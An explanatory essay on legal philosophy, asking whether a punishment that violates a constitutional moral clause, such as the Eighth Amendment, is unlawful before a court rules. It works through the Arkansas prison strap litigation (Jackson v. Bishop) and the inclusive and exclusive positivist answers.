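# Whether conduct that violates a constitutional moral clause is unlawful before a court says so

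## The question, and what "unlawful" can mean

Many constitutions contain moral clauses, which forbid or require something in moral terms. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution bars "cruel and unusual punishments", and the German Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable. These clauses seldom list what they rule out, and courts apply them to one practice at a time, sometimes generations after they took effect. Philosophers of law disagree about whether a practice that violates such a clause is unlawful before a court says so. Some hold that a punishment that is in fact cruel was illegal on the day a guard inflicted it, whether or not any judge had considered it. Others hold that it may have been wrong all along but became illegal only when a court with authority first condemned it.

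The dispute is part of a larger one about whether law can depend on moral truth or only on what legislatures, courts and other officials have done. It also matters in practice because officials carry out the conduct, and people suffer it, before any court has ruled on it.

### The strap in Arkansas

In the 1960s Arkansas ran its state penitentiary as two farms, Cummins (some 1,600 inmates) and Tucker (about 250). Whipping was the main form of discipline. In *Jackson v. Bishop*, Judge Harry Blackmun (1968) described the leather straps as between three and a half and five and a half feet long, about four inches wide and a quarter of an inch thick, with a wooden handle. The prisoner lay face down and was struck on the buttocks. The practice was evidently old, but the State Penitentiary Board did not formally authorise it until 1962, in a resolution that did not specify the form of the whipping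 or set a limit on it.

Three prisoners challenged the practice in federal court. Chief Judge J. Smith Henley (1965), in *Talley v. Stephens*, would not hold that the Constitution forbids all whipping, because it had not historically been understood to forbid corporal punishment. But he required that the whipping not be excessive, that responsible people inflict it as dispassionately as possible, and that convicts be able to know what conduct will bring a whipping and how severe it will be. Henley found no such safeguards in Arkansas and barred further whipping of the three petitioners until the prison had them.

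The Board responded with written rules in January 1966. These named the offences that warranted the strap, capped a whipping at ten lashes and required a hearing before a board of inquiry. William King Jackson and two other inmates, Lyle Edward Ernst and Grady Mask, sued later that year. In *Jackson v. Bishop*, the trial judges, Harris and Young (1967), again declined to condemn the strap in itself. They permanently banned whipping on bare skin and two devices discovered at Tucker: a crank telephone for giving electric shocks and a "teeter board" that prisoners had to balance on. They also suspended all use of the strap until the Board wrote better rules. The prisoners appealed because the Board could have resumed using the strap once it had written those rules.

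On 9 December 1968 the prisoners won. Blackmun, writing for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas, held that using the strap, whatever the safeguards, "in this last third of the 20th century, runs afoul of the Eighth Amendment". Several of his reasons were practical. Guards had already ignored or got round the 1966 rules, and he doubted that any rule could prevent abuse. He also wrote that whipping degrades both the punisher and the punished, that it breeds hatred of the keepers, and that only two states still permitted the strap. The court ordered the penitentiary to stop all corporal punishment.

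That order dealt with the future and left open the legal status of past whippings, such as the one Jackson received on 29 July 1966. A trusty, an inmate with supervisory duties, had accused Jackson and seven others of leaving okra in the field. According to Harris and Young, the head warden at Cummins put the charge to the men and asked for their statements. Jackson said he had bad eyesight, so the warden sent for his medical record, found him certified fit for normal work, and sentenced each man to eight lashes. A second warden, Captain Dean, gave them. Jackson testified that he was bruised and sore for days. When Jackson was whipped, no court had held that the Constitution forbade the strap as such, and one federal judge had declined to do so.

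### Four dates

Any case of this type has the same sequence of dates, and the letters below stand for them throughout.

| Date | What happens | In the strap case |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The moral clause takes effect | 1791 for the federal government, later for the states |
| T2 | Someone does the act | 29 July 1966, the whipping of Jackson |
| T3 | The first ruling: a court with authority decides for the first time that this kind of conduct violates the clause | 9 December 1968 |
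| T4 | A court overrules the first ruling, if one ever does | None so far |

Even T1 is open to argument. The Eighth Amendment at first bound only the federal government, and it reaches the states through the Fourteenth Amendment (1868). Blackmun relied chiefly on *Robinson v. California* (1962) for the point that the ban applies to states, though the Supreme Court had earlier suggested otherwise. Someone who thinks judges find existing law will say the clause bound Arkansas from 1868, while someone who thinks they make law may say 1962. The example works on either view because both dates fall before the whipping.

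People had already thought about whipping at T1. Ryan (2010), in *Does the Eighth Amendment Punishments Clause Prohibit Only Punishments That Are Both Cruel and Unusual?*, recounts that Representative Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire asked Congress in 1789 whether the proposed words would prohibit hanging, whipping and the cutting off of ears. Courts long allowed whipping. In *Commonwealth v. Wyatt*, decided in 1828 under Virginia's own ban on cruel and unusual punishments, the judges upheld a statute that allowed up to thirty-nine stripes at a time. They thought the punishment "odious" but could not call it unusual.

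T3, the date of the first ruling, depends on how one describes the conduct. For whipping without safeguards, it is arguably November 1965, when Henley decided *Talley*. For whipping under any rules, the description used here, it is December 1968. As for T4, the 1968 decision has lasted. The Supreme Court borrowed its language in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), and the citation tracker Syfert lists a 2025 federal appeals decision that cites it as authority.

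About 28 months passed between the whipping of Jackson and the first ruling. Standards of decency may well have changed between 1791 and 1966, but they can hardly have changed much by 1968. Blackmun also relied on testimony from James Bennett, a former director of the federal prisons, that the whippings given to the three plaintiffs were cruel and degrading. So if the strap was cruel at T3, it was almost certainly cruel at T2, and only its legal status remains in doubt.

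### Four questions about one whipping

Someone who asks whether the whipping of Jackson was "illegal" may mean any of these:

- Was the act unlawful at T2, so that Captain Dean broke a legal duty when he used the strap?
- Was it void, that is, without legal effect?
- Does the victim get a remedy?
- Could the actor have known that he was acting unlawfully?

The philosophical dispute is about whether the conduct was unlawful at T2. The Eighth Circuit didn't have to settle that to decide its case, because the prisoners wanted an injunction, which is an order about future conduct. Blackmun only had to find that using the strap violated the Constitution in 1968.

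Voidness is a property of legal acts such as statutes, regulations and contracts, so the Board's rules authorising a blow with a strap can be void, but the blow itself cannot. Lawyers call a measure void from the start if it had no legal effect from the moment it conflicted with the constitution, whatever the date of the judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes the classic American statement, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886): an unconstitutional act is "in legal contemplation, as inoperative as though it had never been passed". Read literally, this would mean Captain Dean had no valid authority for the eight lashes, even though the Board's printed rules allowed them. Courts do not always apply the statement literally, as their practice on retroactive rulings shows.

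A ruling that a law is void can also protect officials who whip prisoners. Arkansas prosecutors charged Jim Bruton, the assistant superintendent who ran Tucker, and two other employees with excessively punishing prisoners in October 1964 and January 1965. They relied on an 1893 statute that made it a felony to punish a convict more severely than the Board had prescribed. Nobody had tested the provision in the 76 years since its enactment. In *State v. Bruton*, Special Chief Justice John Deacon (1969) held for the Arkansas Supreme Court that the statute was unconstitutional because it let an administrative board define a crime, which only the legislature may do. The charges therefore failed, though the court did not find that the defendants had whipped prisoners lawfully. Less than three months earlier, the Eighth Circuit had condemned the strap. Deacon mentioned that ruling but expressly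 left aside whether whipping was cruel.

Whether a victim gets a remedy is a separate matter. Jackson won his case but received no compensation for the eight lashes. He had asked only for an injunction, so the decision does not show whether he could have obtained damages, and he was out on parole by the time it came. The Board had already resolved to abolish corporal punishment in February 1968, but Blackmun held that this did not make the appeal moot. Criminal prosecution did little more for the men whipped at Tucker. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Jim Bruton* reports that he was acquitted in federal court on eight counts of abusing inmates, then pleaded no contest when he faced further proceedings, and never went to jail. Celia Storey writes in Arkansas Online that the plea followed a mistrial over the shock telephone, so it does not show that he was punished for using the strap.

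What a captain could have known about whether a whipping was lawful varied from case to case. Captain Dean could point to the Board's rules and to the refusal of a federal judge, Henley, to outlaw whipping altogether. But Henley had also insisted on proper safeguards, and he had noted that the Arkansas Supreme Court deprecated the whipping of convicts as early as 1884. Captain Mayes at Tucker had a much weaker defense. Nine days before the okra incident, he took Ernst out of the cucumber field and, with no hearing and no other warden present, gave him ten lashes on the bare buttocks. Within about an hour Ernst received ten more. Mayes could see that he was breaking the prison's own rules without having to decide whether whipping was cruel. The Eighth Circuit later condemned the method both men used, but only Dean could plausibly claim to have followed the law as it stood when he acted.

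One can therefore consistently hold that Dean acted unlawfully, that the rules he acted under were void, that Jackson had no remedy for the past and that Dean deserves to be excused. One can also consistently hold that the whipping was lawful in 1966 and that a later court may still order compensation for it. A judge who denies damages, or who excuses an official for lack of warning, is not necessarily ruling that the conduct was lawful when it took place.

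### Legal positivism and the rival answers

Most of the competing answers come from legal positivism or from its critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* (2003) defines positivism as the thesis that the existence and content of law depend on social facts and not on its merits. The English jurist John Austin wrote in the nineteenth century, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." A source is a social fact that makes law, such as a statute, a constitutional text, a ruling or a custom. Positivism does not imply approval of the law it describes. A positivist can think the strap barbarous and still ask whether any source had made it illegal by July 1966.

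The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule of recognition determines which facts count as sources. This rule is the shared practice by which a system's officials identify its law, and it exists because they follow it and criticise colleagues who don't. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sketch of the United States, part of this practice is to accept a federal statute as valid only if Congress enacted it by the prescribed procedure and it is consistent with the constitutional amendments. Whether Congress followed the procedure is a question of historical fact, but whether a punishment is cruel seems to be a moral question, and positivists disagree about how to treat such questions.

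Waluchow (2001), in *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, distinguishes two positions. Inclusive positivists hold that the validity of a legal norm can, but need not, depend on its consistency with moral principles, while exclusive positivists hold that it never can. Both agree that law ultimately rests on social practice. They disagree about whether that practice can make moral truth a test of legal validity, or whether moral words in a constitution merely direct judges to reason morally and then make new law. Hart took the inclusive view, and Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of the exclusive one.

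The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected positivism altogether. He held that the grounds of legality are partly moral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen focused on institutions. Holmes asked what courts will do, and Kelsen asked who has the power to annul a legal act.

Suppose that the strap was in fact cruel in July 1966. The rival views then answer as follows:

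- For an inclusive positivist, if American officials treat cruelty itself as a test of lawful punishment, the whipping was already unlawful and the court recognised as much in 1968.
- For an exclusive positivist, the law on the strap was unsettled until December 1968, and the court made whipping unlawful by its ruling.
- For Dworkin, Jackson already had a legal right not to be whipped, because the best moral justification of American constitutional practice included that right before any judge declared it.
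- For Holmes, the whipping was unlawful in 1966 only so far as a good lawyer could then have predicted that a court would condemn it.
- For Kelsen, the Board's rules were valid law, and a whipping in accordance with them was lawful, until a body with the power to annul the rules did so.

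## Inclusive positivism: the punishment was already unlawful

The best-known statement of inclusive positivism is Hart's reply to Dworkin. Dworkin had read *The Concept of Law* (1961) as claiming that officials identify law only by its pedigree (how an institution adopted it), not by its content. In the book's *Postscript*, published posthumously in 1994, Hart denied that he had ever held such a "plain-fact" theory. Most of his examples concerned pedigree, but he had also written that in some systems, including the United States, the ultimate tests of validity might include "principles of justice or substantive moral values". Hart called his position soft positivism. The American philosopher Jules Coleman defended a similar position in his article *Negative and Positive Positivism* (1982) and developed it at book length in *The Practice of Principle* (2001).

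### From official practice to an unlawful whipping

Applied to the strap, the argument has four steps:

1. American officials share a practice of treating the Eighth Amendment as binding.
2. Under that practice, cruelty itself is a test of whether a punishment is lawful.
3. Whipping a prisoner with the strap is cruel.
4. The whipping at T2 was therefore unlawful when Captain Dean carried it out, and the Eighth Circuit reported that fact at T3.

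The Arkansas litigation illustrates step 1. Even the judges who declined to condemn the strap itself, Henley in 1965 and Harris and Young in 1967, tested the state's conduct against the Eighth Amendment.

Step 2 is also a disputable claim about practice. If officials took the clause to ban only what people thought cruel in 1791, a historian could settle whether the strap was lawful. It probably would be, since courts allowed whipping for generations afterwards. Henley tended toward this reading when he relied on how people had historically understood the clause. The inclusive argument requires officials to ask instead whether a punishment is cruel, whatever anyone has previously thought about it.

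Step 3 is a moral claim. The size of the strap, the bruises and the guards' evasion of the rules are relevant to it, but someone who knew these facts would still have to judge whether the punishment was cruel. The argument depends on the assumption that such a judgment can be correct or mistaken regardless of what a court decides, and Hart himself was cautious about that assumption.

One can compress the argument into a condition:

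> A punishment inflicted at T2 is unlawful under the clause at T2 if and only if (a) the clause is in force at T2 and (b) the punishment is cruel.

Part (a) is a social fact, because it depends on what people enacted and what officials accept. Part (b) is a moral fact. The condition doesn't mention a ruling, so the whipping of Jackson would have been just as unlawful if the three prisoners had never sued. The condition covers only illegality under the clause, not breaches of the Board's own rules like Captain Mayes's. For simplicity, it leaves out the word "unusual", which depends at least partly on how common a punishment is.

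Without part (a), the strap could be lawful however cruel it was. Hart's example of a system with a pure pedigree test was the United Kingdom, where whatever Parliament enacts is law, so Parliament could make whipping lawful by authorising it. Coleman uses the term negative positivism for the claim that there could be a legal system in which morality is not a condition of legality. Coleman (1998), in *Incorporationism, Conventionality, and the Practical Difference Thesis*, adds that law and morality need not diverge in such a system, since its laws might all happen to be decent. His more basic claim is that law everywhere rests on a convention among officials, and the convention among American officials happens to include moral tests.

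Dworkin objected that a convention requires agreement, while moral tests produce disagreement. Coleman answered by distinguishing the content of a rule from its application. Brian Bix's *Patrolling the Boundaries* (1999), a survey of these debates, gives the example of judges who agree that statutes contrary to equality are void but disagree about what equality requires. These judges share a rule and argue about its application. Dworkin doubted the distinction and said that any disagreement can be described either way. Coleman replied that both descriptions may be possible without being equally apt. He conceded that some disputes do concern content, such as *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Supreme Court claimed the power to refuse to give effect to unconstitutional statutes.

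The strap litigation seems to contain disagreements of both kinds. One can read Harris and Young as accepting the same test as Blackmun and applying it more leniently, since they banned whipping on bare skin but not the strap itself. Henley's appeal to history looks more like a disagreement about what the test was. If most American judges in 1966 had shared his approach, no convention would have made cruelty itself the test, and the inclusive argument would fail at step 2 however cruel the strap was.

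Hart's own text is also ambiguous. Soper (1998), in *Two Puzzles from the Postscript*, points out that Hart sometimes seems to claim only that judges agree that a moral standard is relevant. Soper calls this formal incorporation, and on that reading a judge who applies the standard to a new case is legislating. Hart would then agree with exclusive positivists that the Eighth Circuit made new law about the strap in 1968. Soper sets this reading aside. The inclusive argument needs what he calls substantive incorporation, in which the correct moral answer is already part of the law when the judge reaches it.

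### Tests that defeat a rule and tests that create one

Morality could enter a rule of recognition in two ways, and the argument about the strap depends on only one of them. The Cambridge philosopher Matthew Kramer distinguishes them in his chapter for Bustamante, de Matos and Coelho's *Law, Morality and Judicial Reasoning* (2024). First, officials may treat consistency with some or all moral principles as a necessary condition for a norm to be law. Kramer uses "inclusive legal positivism" only for the claim that this is possible. Second, officials may treat moral correctness as sufficient, so that a sound moral principle is law even if nobody has enacted it or relied on it in a judgment. Kramer calls the claim that this is possible "incorporationism", though Coleman uses that word for inclusive positivism in general.

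The Arkansas Board's rules of January 1966 illustrate the necessary condition. The Board adopted them, so they had the right pedigree, but under the inclusive reading of the Eighth Amendment they could not make a cruel punishment lawful. The usual illustration of a sufficient condition is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case in which the court refused to let a grandson inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The court relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are law because of their moral content. Hart replied in the *Postscript* that this principle also has a pedigree, because courts have consistently invoked it (Zhou, *Conventions, Disagreements, and (Hart's) Inclusive Legal Positivism*, 2026).

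Kramer thinks a system whose only test of law was moral correctness is logically possible but could not work in any society larger than a handful of families. People understand morality too differently for such a system to give them uniform guidance, and on many points of detail morality has no single answer. He defends a moderate version, in which moral principles become law only where the enacted and judge-made law is indeterminate. In his chapter he also corrects his *Where Law and Morality Meet* (2004), which gave moral principles this role in "hard cases". A case is hard if experts disagree or are unsure, which can happen even when the question has a correct answer. Waluchow has also retreated from the extreme version, which he supported in an early article.

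None of this affects the case of the strap, because the Eighth Amendment is an enacted norm that forbids inflicting cruel punishments. It therefore applies to the whipping itself as well as to the rules that permitted it. The inclusive positivist needs to claim only that a moral test can defeat the Board's permission.

The Constitution never mentions straps, but a norm against whipping with one is an application of the enacted ban, much as a ban on lorries over ten tonnes applies to a lorry that nobody has weighed. Enactment gives the ban its authority, and the moral facts determine which punishments fall under it. This answers a critic who might suspect that the stronger kind of test has returned and that the norm is law simply because it is morally correct. Even writers who disagree about inclusive positivism regard this limited version as its more defensible form. Zhou defends Hart by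 arguing that moral merit can be necessary but never sufficient for legal validity. Thomas Adams's *Criteria of Validity* (2025) rejects moral tests of validity altogether, but still describes Waluchow's version, in which morality limits what would otherwise be valid law, as the "most plausible and intuitive".

### The evidence from practice

Waluchow, a Canadian philosopher and Hart's last doctoral student, drew much of his case from the way people argue about constitutional rights. He wrote the book *Inclusive Legal Positivism* (1994), and in *Charter Challenges* he uses the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms to test the rival theories. He argues that inclusive positivism better explains what happens when someone challenges a law's validity under the Charter. On his view, the moral rights in the Charter are among the tests that Canadian laws must pass to be valid. When a court strikes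 down a law for violating one of those rights, it finds that the law has failed a test that already applied to it.

The wording of the Charter fits this account. Section 12 protects people from "cruel and unusual treatment or punishment". Under section 24, anyone whose rights "have been infringed or denied" may apply to a court for a remedy. The infringement comes before the application, and therefore before the ruling. Adams quotes Waluchow's similar claim that the American Bill of Rights "does seem to permit citizens to challenge legal validity on moral grounds".

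The Arkansas prisoners claimed that the strap violated the Eighth Amendment, a clause already in force. Blackmun answered in the same terms and did not present the ban as a new rule. Soper draws a comparison with believers whose church leader announces a revelation condemning some practice. They would probably say that the leader had revealed what God's law was all along, and they would find it odd to call the announcement new legislation.

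Judges do not consistently talk this way, however. Adams points out that courts call unconstitutional acts "null" or "void ab initio" (void from the start), and then invalidate them. If an act never had legal force, he argues, there is nothing to invalidate. He also considers the law before major constitutional rulings. Until *Roe v. Wade* (1973), abortion was a crime in Texas unless the woman's life was in danger. Until *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), several states segregated their schools by law. Adams thinks these statutes were valid until the Supreme Court set them aside, and would have remained binding if nobody had challenged them or the Court had wrongly upheld them. The philosopher Kenneth Himma bases a separate argument on such wrong rulings.

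Adams concludes that a constitutional limit gives courts a duty to strike down offending laws and is not a condition for those laws to exist. If he is right, the Board's rules governed Arkansas prisons until 1968 and Dean's whipping was lawful when he gave it.

Waluchow can reply to this because, as Bix notes, he separates whether a law is valid from whether a court must apply it. A prison official might have a duty, for the sake of order, to follow the Board's rules until a court decides whether they are valid, even if they are not. The examples of Texas and the segregated schools would then show that officials enforced the statutes, and perhaps had reason to, but not whether the statutes were valid. The phrase "strike down" doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge who uses it may mean that she is ending a valid law or that she is declaring with authority that it never was one.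 Bix also quotes the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's remark that one can expect legal actors "to say and do inconsistent things". If so, their words alone are unlikely to vindicate either theory.

Some of the evidence also fits both inclusive and exclusive positivism, since both can accept that Blackmun had a legal duty to ask whether the strap was cruel. Coleman explains that many positivists think a judge is legally bound to apply certain moral standards that are not themselves law, somewhat as a judge may have to apply foreign law. He thinks it matters little whether we call these standards law, provided that any that do count as law meet the conditions in a rule of recognition. But the label matters a good deal for the whipping of Jackson. If the ban on cruelty was law for everyone, Dean already had a duty not to use the strap, whereas if it was only an instruction to judges, he had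 no such duty until they carried it out.

The most useful evidence for the inclusive view is the way people complain about past violations. Jackson's lawyers did not have to argue that the court should begin to protect prisoners from the strap, and the Charter provides remedies for past infringements. This is good evidence of how lawyers and litigants understand their law, but weaker evidence that they understand it correctly, since people could speak the same way about a right that the court was in fact creating.

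### Can there be law that nobody can identify?

A common objection is that law has to guide people, and they cannot follow a law they cannot identify. If nobody could establish in July 1966 that the strap was illegal, it seems empty to insist that it was. Hart's account of law lends this some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he says that the rules officials use to manage other rules specify, among other things, how people may "conclusively" ascertain those other rules. A test that leads one federal judge to permit whipping and another to forbid it does not look conclusive.

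Coleman replies that the objection rests on a confusion between validation and identification. A criterion of validation determines what makes a norm law, while a criterion of identification is used to find out which norms are law. Bix reproduces Coleman's example of a simple legal system in which whatever Dworkin says is law. In that system, the most reliable way to learn the law might be to listen to Raz, perhaps because Raz reports Dworkin's pronouncements more clearly than Dworkin does, but Raz's reports would not make anything law. Similarly, the cruelty of the strap could have made the whipping of Jackson unlawful in 1966, even though the best way to establish this, an Eighth Circuit ruling, was not available until 1968.

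Laws with an ordinary pedigree can also go unnoticed. Soper mentions a fictional case by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which a judge finds a forgotten precedent that would overturn what everyone had taken the law to be. Most lawyers would accept that the precedent was part of the law even while it was forgotten. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone who opens the right volume can read a precedent, whereas people who know everything about the strap may still disagree about whether it is cruel. But it shows that a rule can be law when nobody has identified it.

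Coleman tests his reply on a more extreme system, whose only rule is that the law is whatever is just. Suppose everyone there learns the law from a famous Swede with unfailing moral judgment. They can identify it without doing any moral reasoning themselves, although justice is still what makes it law. The philosopher Scott Shapiro suggested to Coleman that the Swede would be the real authority in that society, because people would be following his judgment. By contrast, a lawyer who tells a client about a statute only passes on what the legislature decided. If Shapiro is right, a prison officer who learned from the Eighth Circuit that the strap was cruel would be obeying the court's judgment, and the ruling would do more than report existing law.

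Shapiro also argued that officials typically use the rule of recognition both to validate law and to identify it. This is a serious difficulty for Coleman, because judges, unlike citizens, have nobody like the Swede to consult. Henley and Blackmun had to apply the test of cruelty themselves. Coleman admitted that he was undecided on both points. He thought Shapiro's response about the Swede depended on Raz's disputed theory of authority, which is the main support for exclusive positivism. He also withdrew an earlier claim that Raz's argument rested on ordinary citizens' need to identify the law without controversy. His distinction therefore answers the common objection more fully than it answers Raz.

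Hart resisted the objection for a different reason. Dworkin had suggested that the best case for positivism was that it gives everyone fair warning before the state uses force. Hart rejected this defence in the *Postscript*. He accepted that advance notice could be a moral merit of law but denied that providing it was law's purpose. The only general purpose he would attribute to law was to guide conduct and provide standards for criticising it. A moral clause may provide such a standard even where it guides conduct badly. Dean might have learned little from the word "cruel" on the morning he whipped Jackson, but a judge, or Dean himself, could later use it to assess what he had done.

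A legal system needs plenty of law that people can easily identify. Kramer makes this point against a system whose only test for law is moral correctness, and it also explains why an inclusive positivist can accept a few contested tests. Arkansas had statutes, precedents and prison regulations that people could look up, and these still functioned despite the uncertainty about the strap.

People could have identified the strap as cruel before 1968. Bennett readily called the whippings cruel when he testified, and a prison captain could have reached the same conclusion in 1966, though after Henley's decision he could not have been confident that the courts would agree.

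## Exclusive positivism: the law was unsettled until the ruling

Exclusive positivists can agree that a captain might have recognised the strap as cruel in 1966 but deny that its cruelty made it illegal. Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher who studied under Hart at Oxford, set out the view in two essays in his book *The Authority of Law* (1979). In *Legal Positivism and the Sources of Law* he argued that people can establish the existence and content of any law from social facts, without moral argument. He called this the sources thesis. In his view, the law on a question is settled when legal sources answer it, and a court then applies that law. When the sources give no answer, the law is unsettled, and a court that decides the question makes new law.

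The sources available in July 1966 included a constitutional text containing the word "cruel", the Arkansas Board's rules, and a few decisions such as Henley's. On Raz's view, none of them settled whether whipping with the strap under proper rules was cruel. The Eighth Circuit had to reason morally to answer that question, and its answer was new law.

Raz's main argument is about authority. An authority is useful because people can act on its decision instead of weighing all the reasons themselves. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, and can discover her decision only by working out who ought to win, she has not helped them. Law claims authority, so people must be able to identify the law without reopening the questions it is meant to settle. Captain Dean would have had to judge for himself whether the strap was cruel before he could learn from the word "cruel" whether to use it.

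Scott Shapiro reaches the same conclusion by considering how rules guide people. In Adams's summary, Shapiro argues that legal rules make a practical difference to the decisions of those who accept them, and that moral standards do not. A captain who already took care not to be cruel would presumably act the same way with or without a constitutional ban on cruelty. A ban on the strap would be different, because he could obey it without forming any view about cruelty.

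### How a court can apply morality without making it law

Raz thought judges were still bound by the word "cruel". The Eighth Amendment is itself a source, and it gives courts the power to forbid a punishment and a legal duty to use that power on the basis of moral reasoning about cruelty. Raz called a power that comes with such a duty a directed power. A judge who upheld the strap merely to save the state money would breach the duty, even though no source had yet settled whether the strap was lawful.

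When the Eighth Circuit exercised this power in December 1968, its ruling became a new source. From then on a warden in Arkansas could learn that the strap was illegal by reading the decision, even if he thought whipping humane. But the ruling was binding only within the Eighth Circuit. On the exclusive view, two equally cruel whippings in January 1969 could have differed in legal status if one took place in Arkansas and the other in a state where no court had ruled. An inclusive positivist who thinks that American practice makes cruelty a test of lawful punishment would call both unlawful.

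Raz argued that a judge can have a legal duty to apply a standard that is not law, and he used foreign law as a comparison. An English court sometimes has to decide a dispute over a contract governed by French law. The judge must find out what French law requires and decide accordingly, and she can get it wrong. This does not make French law part of English law, which contains only the rule for when to apply it. In Raz's view, a judge who applies a moral clause likewise uses morality to reach a decision without turning morality into law.

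The comparison shows that judges can have a duty to apply standards from outside their own legal system, but it does not show that the parties' legal position is open until they do. If a seller fails to deliver under a contract governed by French law, an English lawyer would say that he broke the contract that day, well before any judgment. Raz can explain the difference, because a lawyer can identify French law from French sources without moral argument, whereas nobody can identify cruelty that way. But this explanation relies on the sources thesis, and so on the argument from authority. Someone who rejects that argument can accept everything Raz wrote about foreign law and still think that Dean broke the law in 1966.

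In a later essay, *Incorporation by Law* (2004), Raz questioned whether moral clauses bring morality into the law at all. He argued that morality applies to judges, as human beings, whether or not a constitution mentions it. We therefore need to explain how legislators can ever make it right for a judge to set moral considerations aside, as statutes and regulations often do. If a valid rule prescribes eight lashes for leaving okra in the field, a judge who would have preferred four is supposed to apply the rule anyway. Raz suggested that a moral clause limits lawmakers' power to exclude moral considerations in this way. On this view, the Eighth Amendment prevented the Arkansas Board from using its rules to stop a court from considering whether the strap was cruel.

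If that is right, why could Dean not also consider it and treat the Board's rules as having no force? Adams quotes an answer from Andrei Marmor, another exclusive positivist, who writes that when a law seems to infringe a constitutional requirement of fairness, it is "never simply up to us" to decide whether to abide by it. Judges decide, and only their decision has authority. Dean may well have had a moral duty to refuse to whip Jackson, but on Marmor's account his own moral judgment could not have served as a legal ruling on the Board's rules.

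Leslie Green offers another reason for distinguishing law from morality. Legislators can change the law in a single act, but nobody can change morality that way. If Americans repealed the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional ban would disappear, but the strap would be as cruel as before. Adams uses this argument against inclusive positivism. It counts against the claim that morality itself becomes part of the law, but not against the narrower claim that a ban that people enacted and can repeal applies to whatever punishments are in fact cruel.

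### Unsettled does not mean lawful

It is easy to infer that if the strap became unlawful only in 1968, then Dean whipped Jackson lawfully in 1966. Exclusive positivism does not entail this. The view leaves room for three descriptions of the whipping at T2:

- It was legally permitted, because no source prohibited it.
- It was neither lawful nor unlawful, because the sources did not settle the matter.
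- It was a moral wrong that courts already had a duty to condemn if someone brought the case before them.

Raz accepted the reasoning behind the first description for cases in which the law is silent. In *Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps*, the other of his 1979 essays, he argued that conduct is legally permitted if the law contains nothing against it. He thought this followed from the meaning of "permitted", so no law has to enact it. Navarro (2024) criticises Raz's arguments for this claim and contends that silence can leave genuine gaps in the law.

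But the Eighth Amendment applied to all punishments, including the strap, and nobody could say what it required without making a moral judgment. As Navarro explains, Raz attributed ordinary gaps in the law to imprecise concepts in legal norms and to conflicting legal reasons. Raz also thought that the law has a gap whenever it makes something depend on a moral consideration.

Raz's example was a legal system in which contracts are valid only if they are not immoral. A contract that meets all the other conditions is valid on the face of it, but according to Raz, the statement that it is conclusively valid is neither true nor false until a court decides. The whipping of Jackson can be described in the same way. It was lawful on the face of it, because the Board's rules authorised the strap and eight lashes were within the Board's limit of ten. But the question of whether it was lawful all things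 considered had no answer until a court ruled. Dean could truthfully have said that no source had made the strap illegal, but not that the law had conclusively approved it.

Raz accepted both the second description and the third, which adds the duty of the courts. Suppose Jackson had appeared before a federal judge on 28 July 1966, the day before the whipping. The judge would have had a legal duty to consider whether the strap was cruel and to decide on that basis. If it was cruel, the right decision would have been to forbid it. So the law already gave Jackson a way to complain, even though on this view he had no settled legal right not to be whipped by Dean.

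Other writers come closer to saying the whipping was permitted. The Oxford philosopher John Gardner held that a punishment violates the Eighth Amendment only if officials have authoritatively determined that it is cruel. Read literally, this means that the strap's cruelty had no bearing on its legality before a court considered it, so nothing would have overridden the Board's permission in 1966. Kelsen's view that the Board's rules were valid until annulled leads to a similar result.

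These differences matter when judging the officials afterwards. If the law permitted the whipping, a later court that ruled that it had been illegal in 1966 would be contradicting the law of that time. If the law was unsettled, the court would be filling a gap, though Dworkin thought it unfair to the losing party to apply new law to past conduct. Courts have developed their own rules for the separate question of how far back a ruling should apply.

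### Acts that the sources had already settled

Under exclusive positivism, conduct that violates a moral clause can be unlawful before a court rules on that exact conduct. An act is unlawful at T2 if the legal sources at that date forbid it in terms that people can apply without moral argument. The clearest example in Arkansas is Captain Mayes's whipping of Ernst, which plainly broke the Board's written rules and would have broken them even without the Eighth Amendment.

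Earlier rulings can settle how the clause itself applies. In *Wilkerson v. Utah* (1878) the Supreme Court allowed an execution by shooting but wrote that the amendment forbids punishments of torture. Adams cites the case for two examples of such punishments, disembowelling and burning alive. The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, so the remark alone may not have been strictly binding. But the Court returned to the point in *In re Kemmler* (1890), describing punishments as cruel when they involve torture or a lingering death. By the 1960s an exclusive positivist could point to a long judicial custom of treating torture as forbidden.

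The law on the crank telephone at Tucker, which gave prisoners electric shocks, was settled before Harris and Young became the first judges to condemn the device in 1967. Judges had already accepted that the clause forbids torture, and "torture" has a fairly definite ordinary meaning, which includes deliberately inflicting severe pain on a prisoner. A warden could apply that meaning to electric shocks without a theory of cruelty or a separate ruling on the device.

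For an exclusive positivist, the law on the strap was unsettled. Guards had whipped prisoners for generations, often with the approval of courts, and English speakers who agreed about every physical detail of a whipping could disagree about whether to call it cruel. Henley's refusal to condemn the practice didn't settle that the strap was lawful, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. If the Supreme Court had upheld whipping under the Eighth Amendment before 1966, an exclusive positivist would say that the law was settled and the strap was lawful until the Court changed its mind.

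Adams argues that if no judge had ever mentioned torture, the exclusive view would imply that the Eighth Amendment did not prohibit it as a punishment until a court said so. He finds this hard to believe, and most lawyers would probably agree. The exclusive positivist can reply that the text's ordinary meaning already covers such cases. Everyone who enacted the ban in 1791 would have understood "cruel" to include burning a person alive, and a historian can establish that without deciding what cruelty really is.

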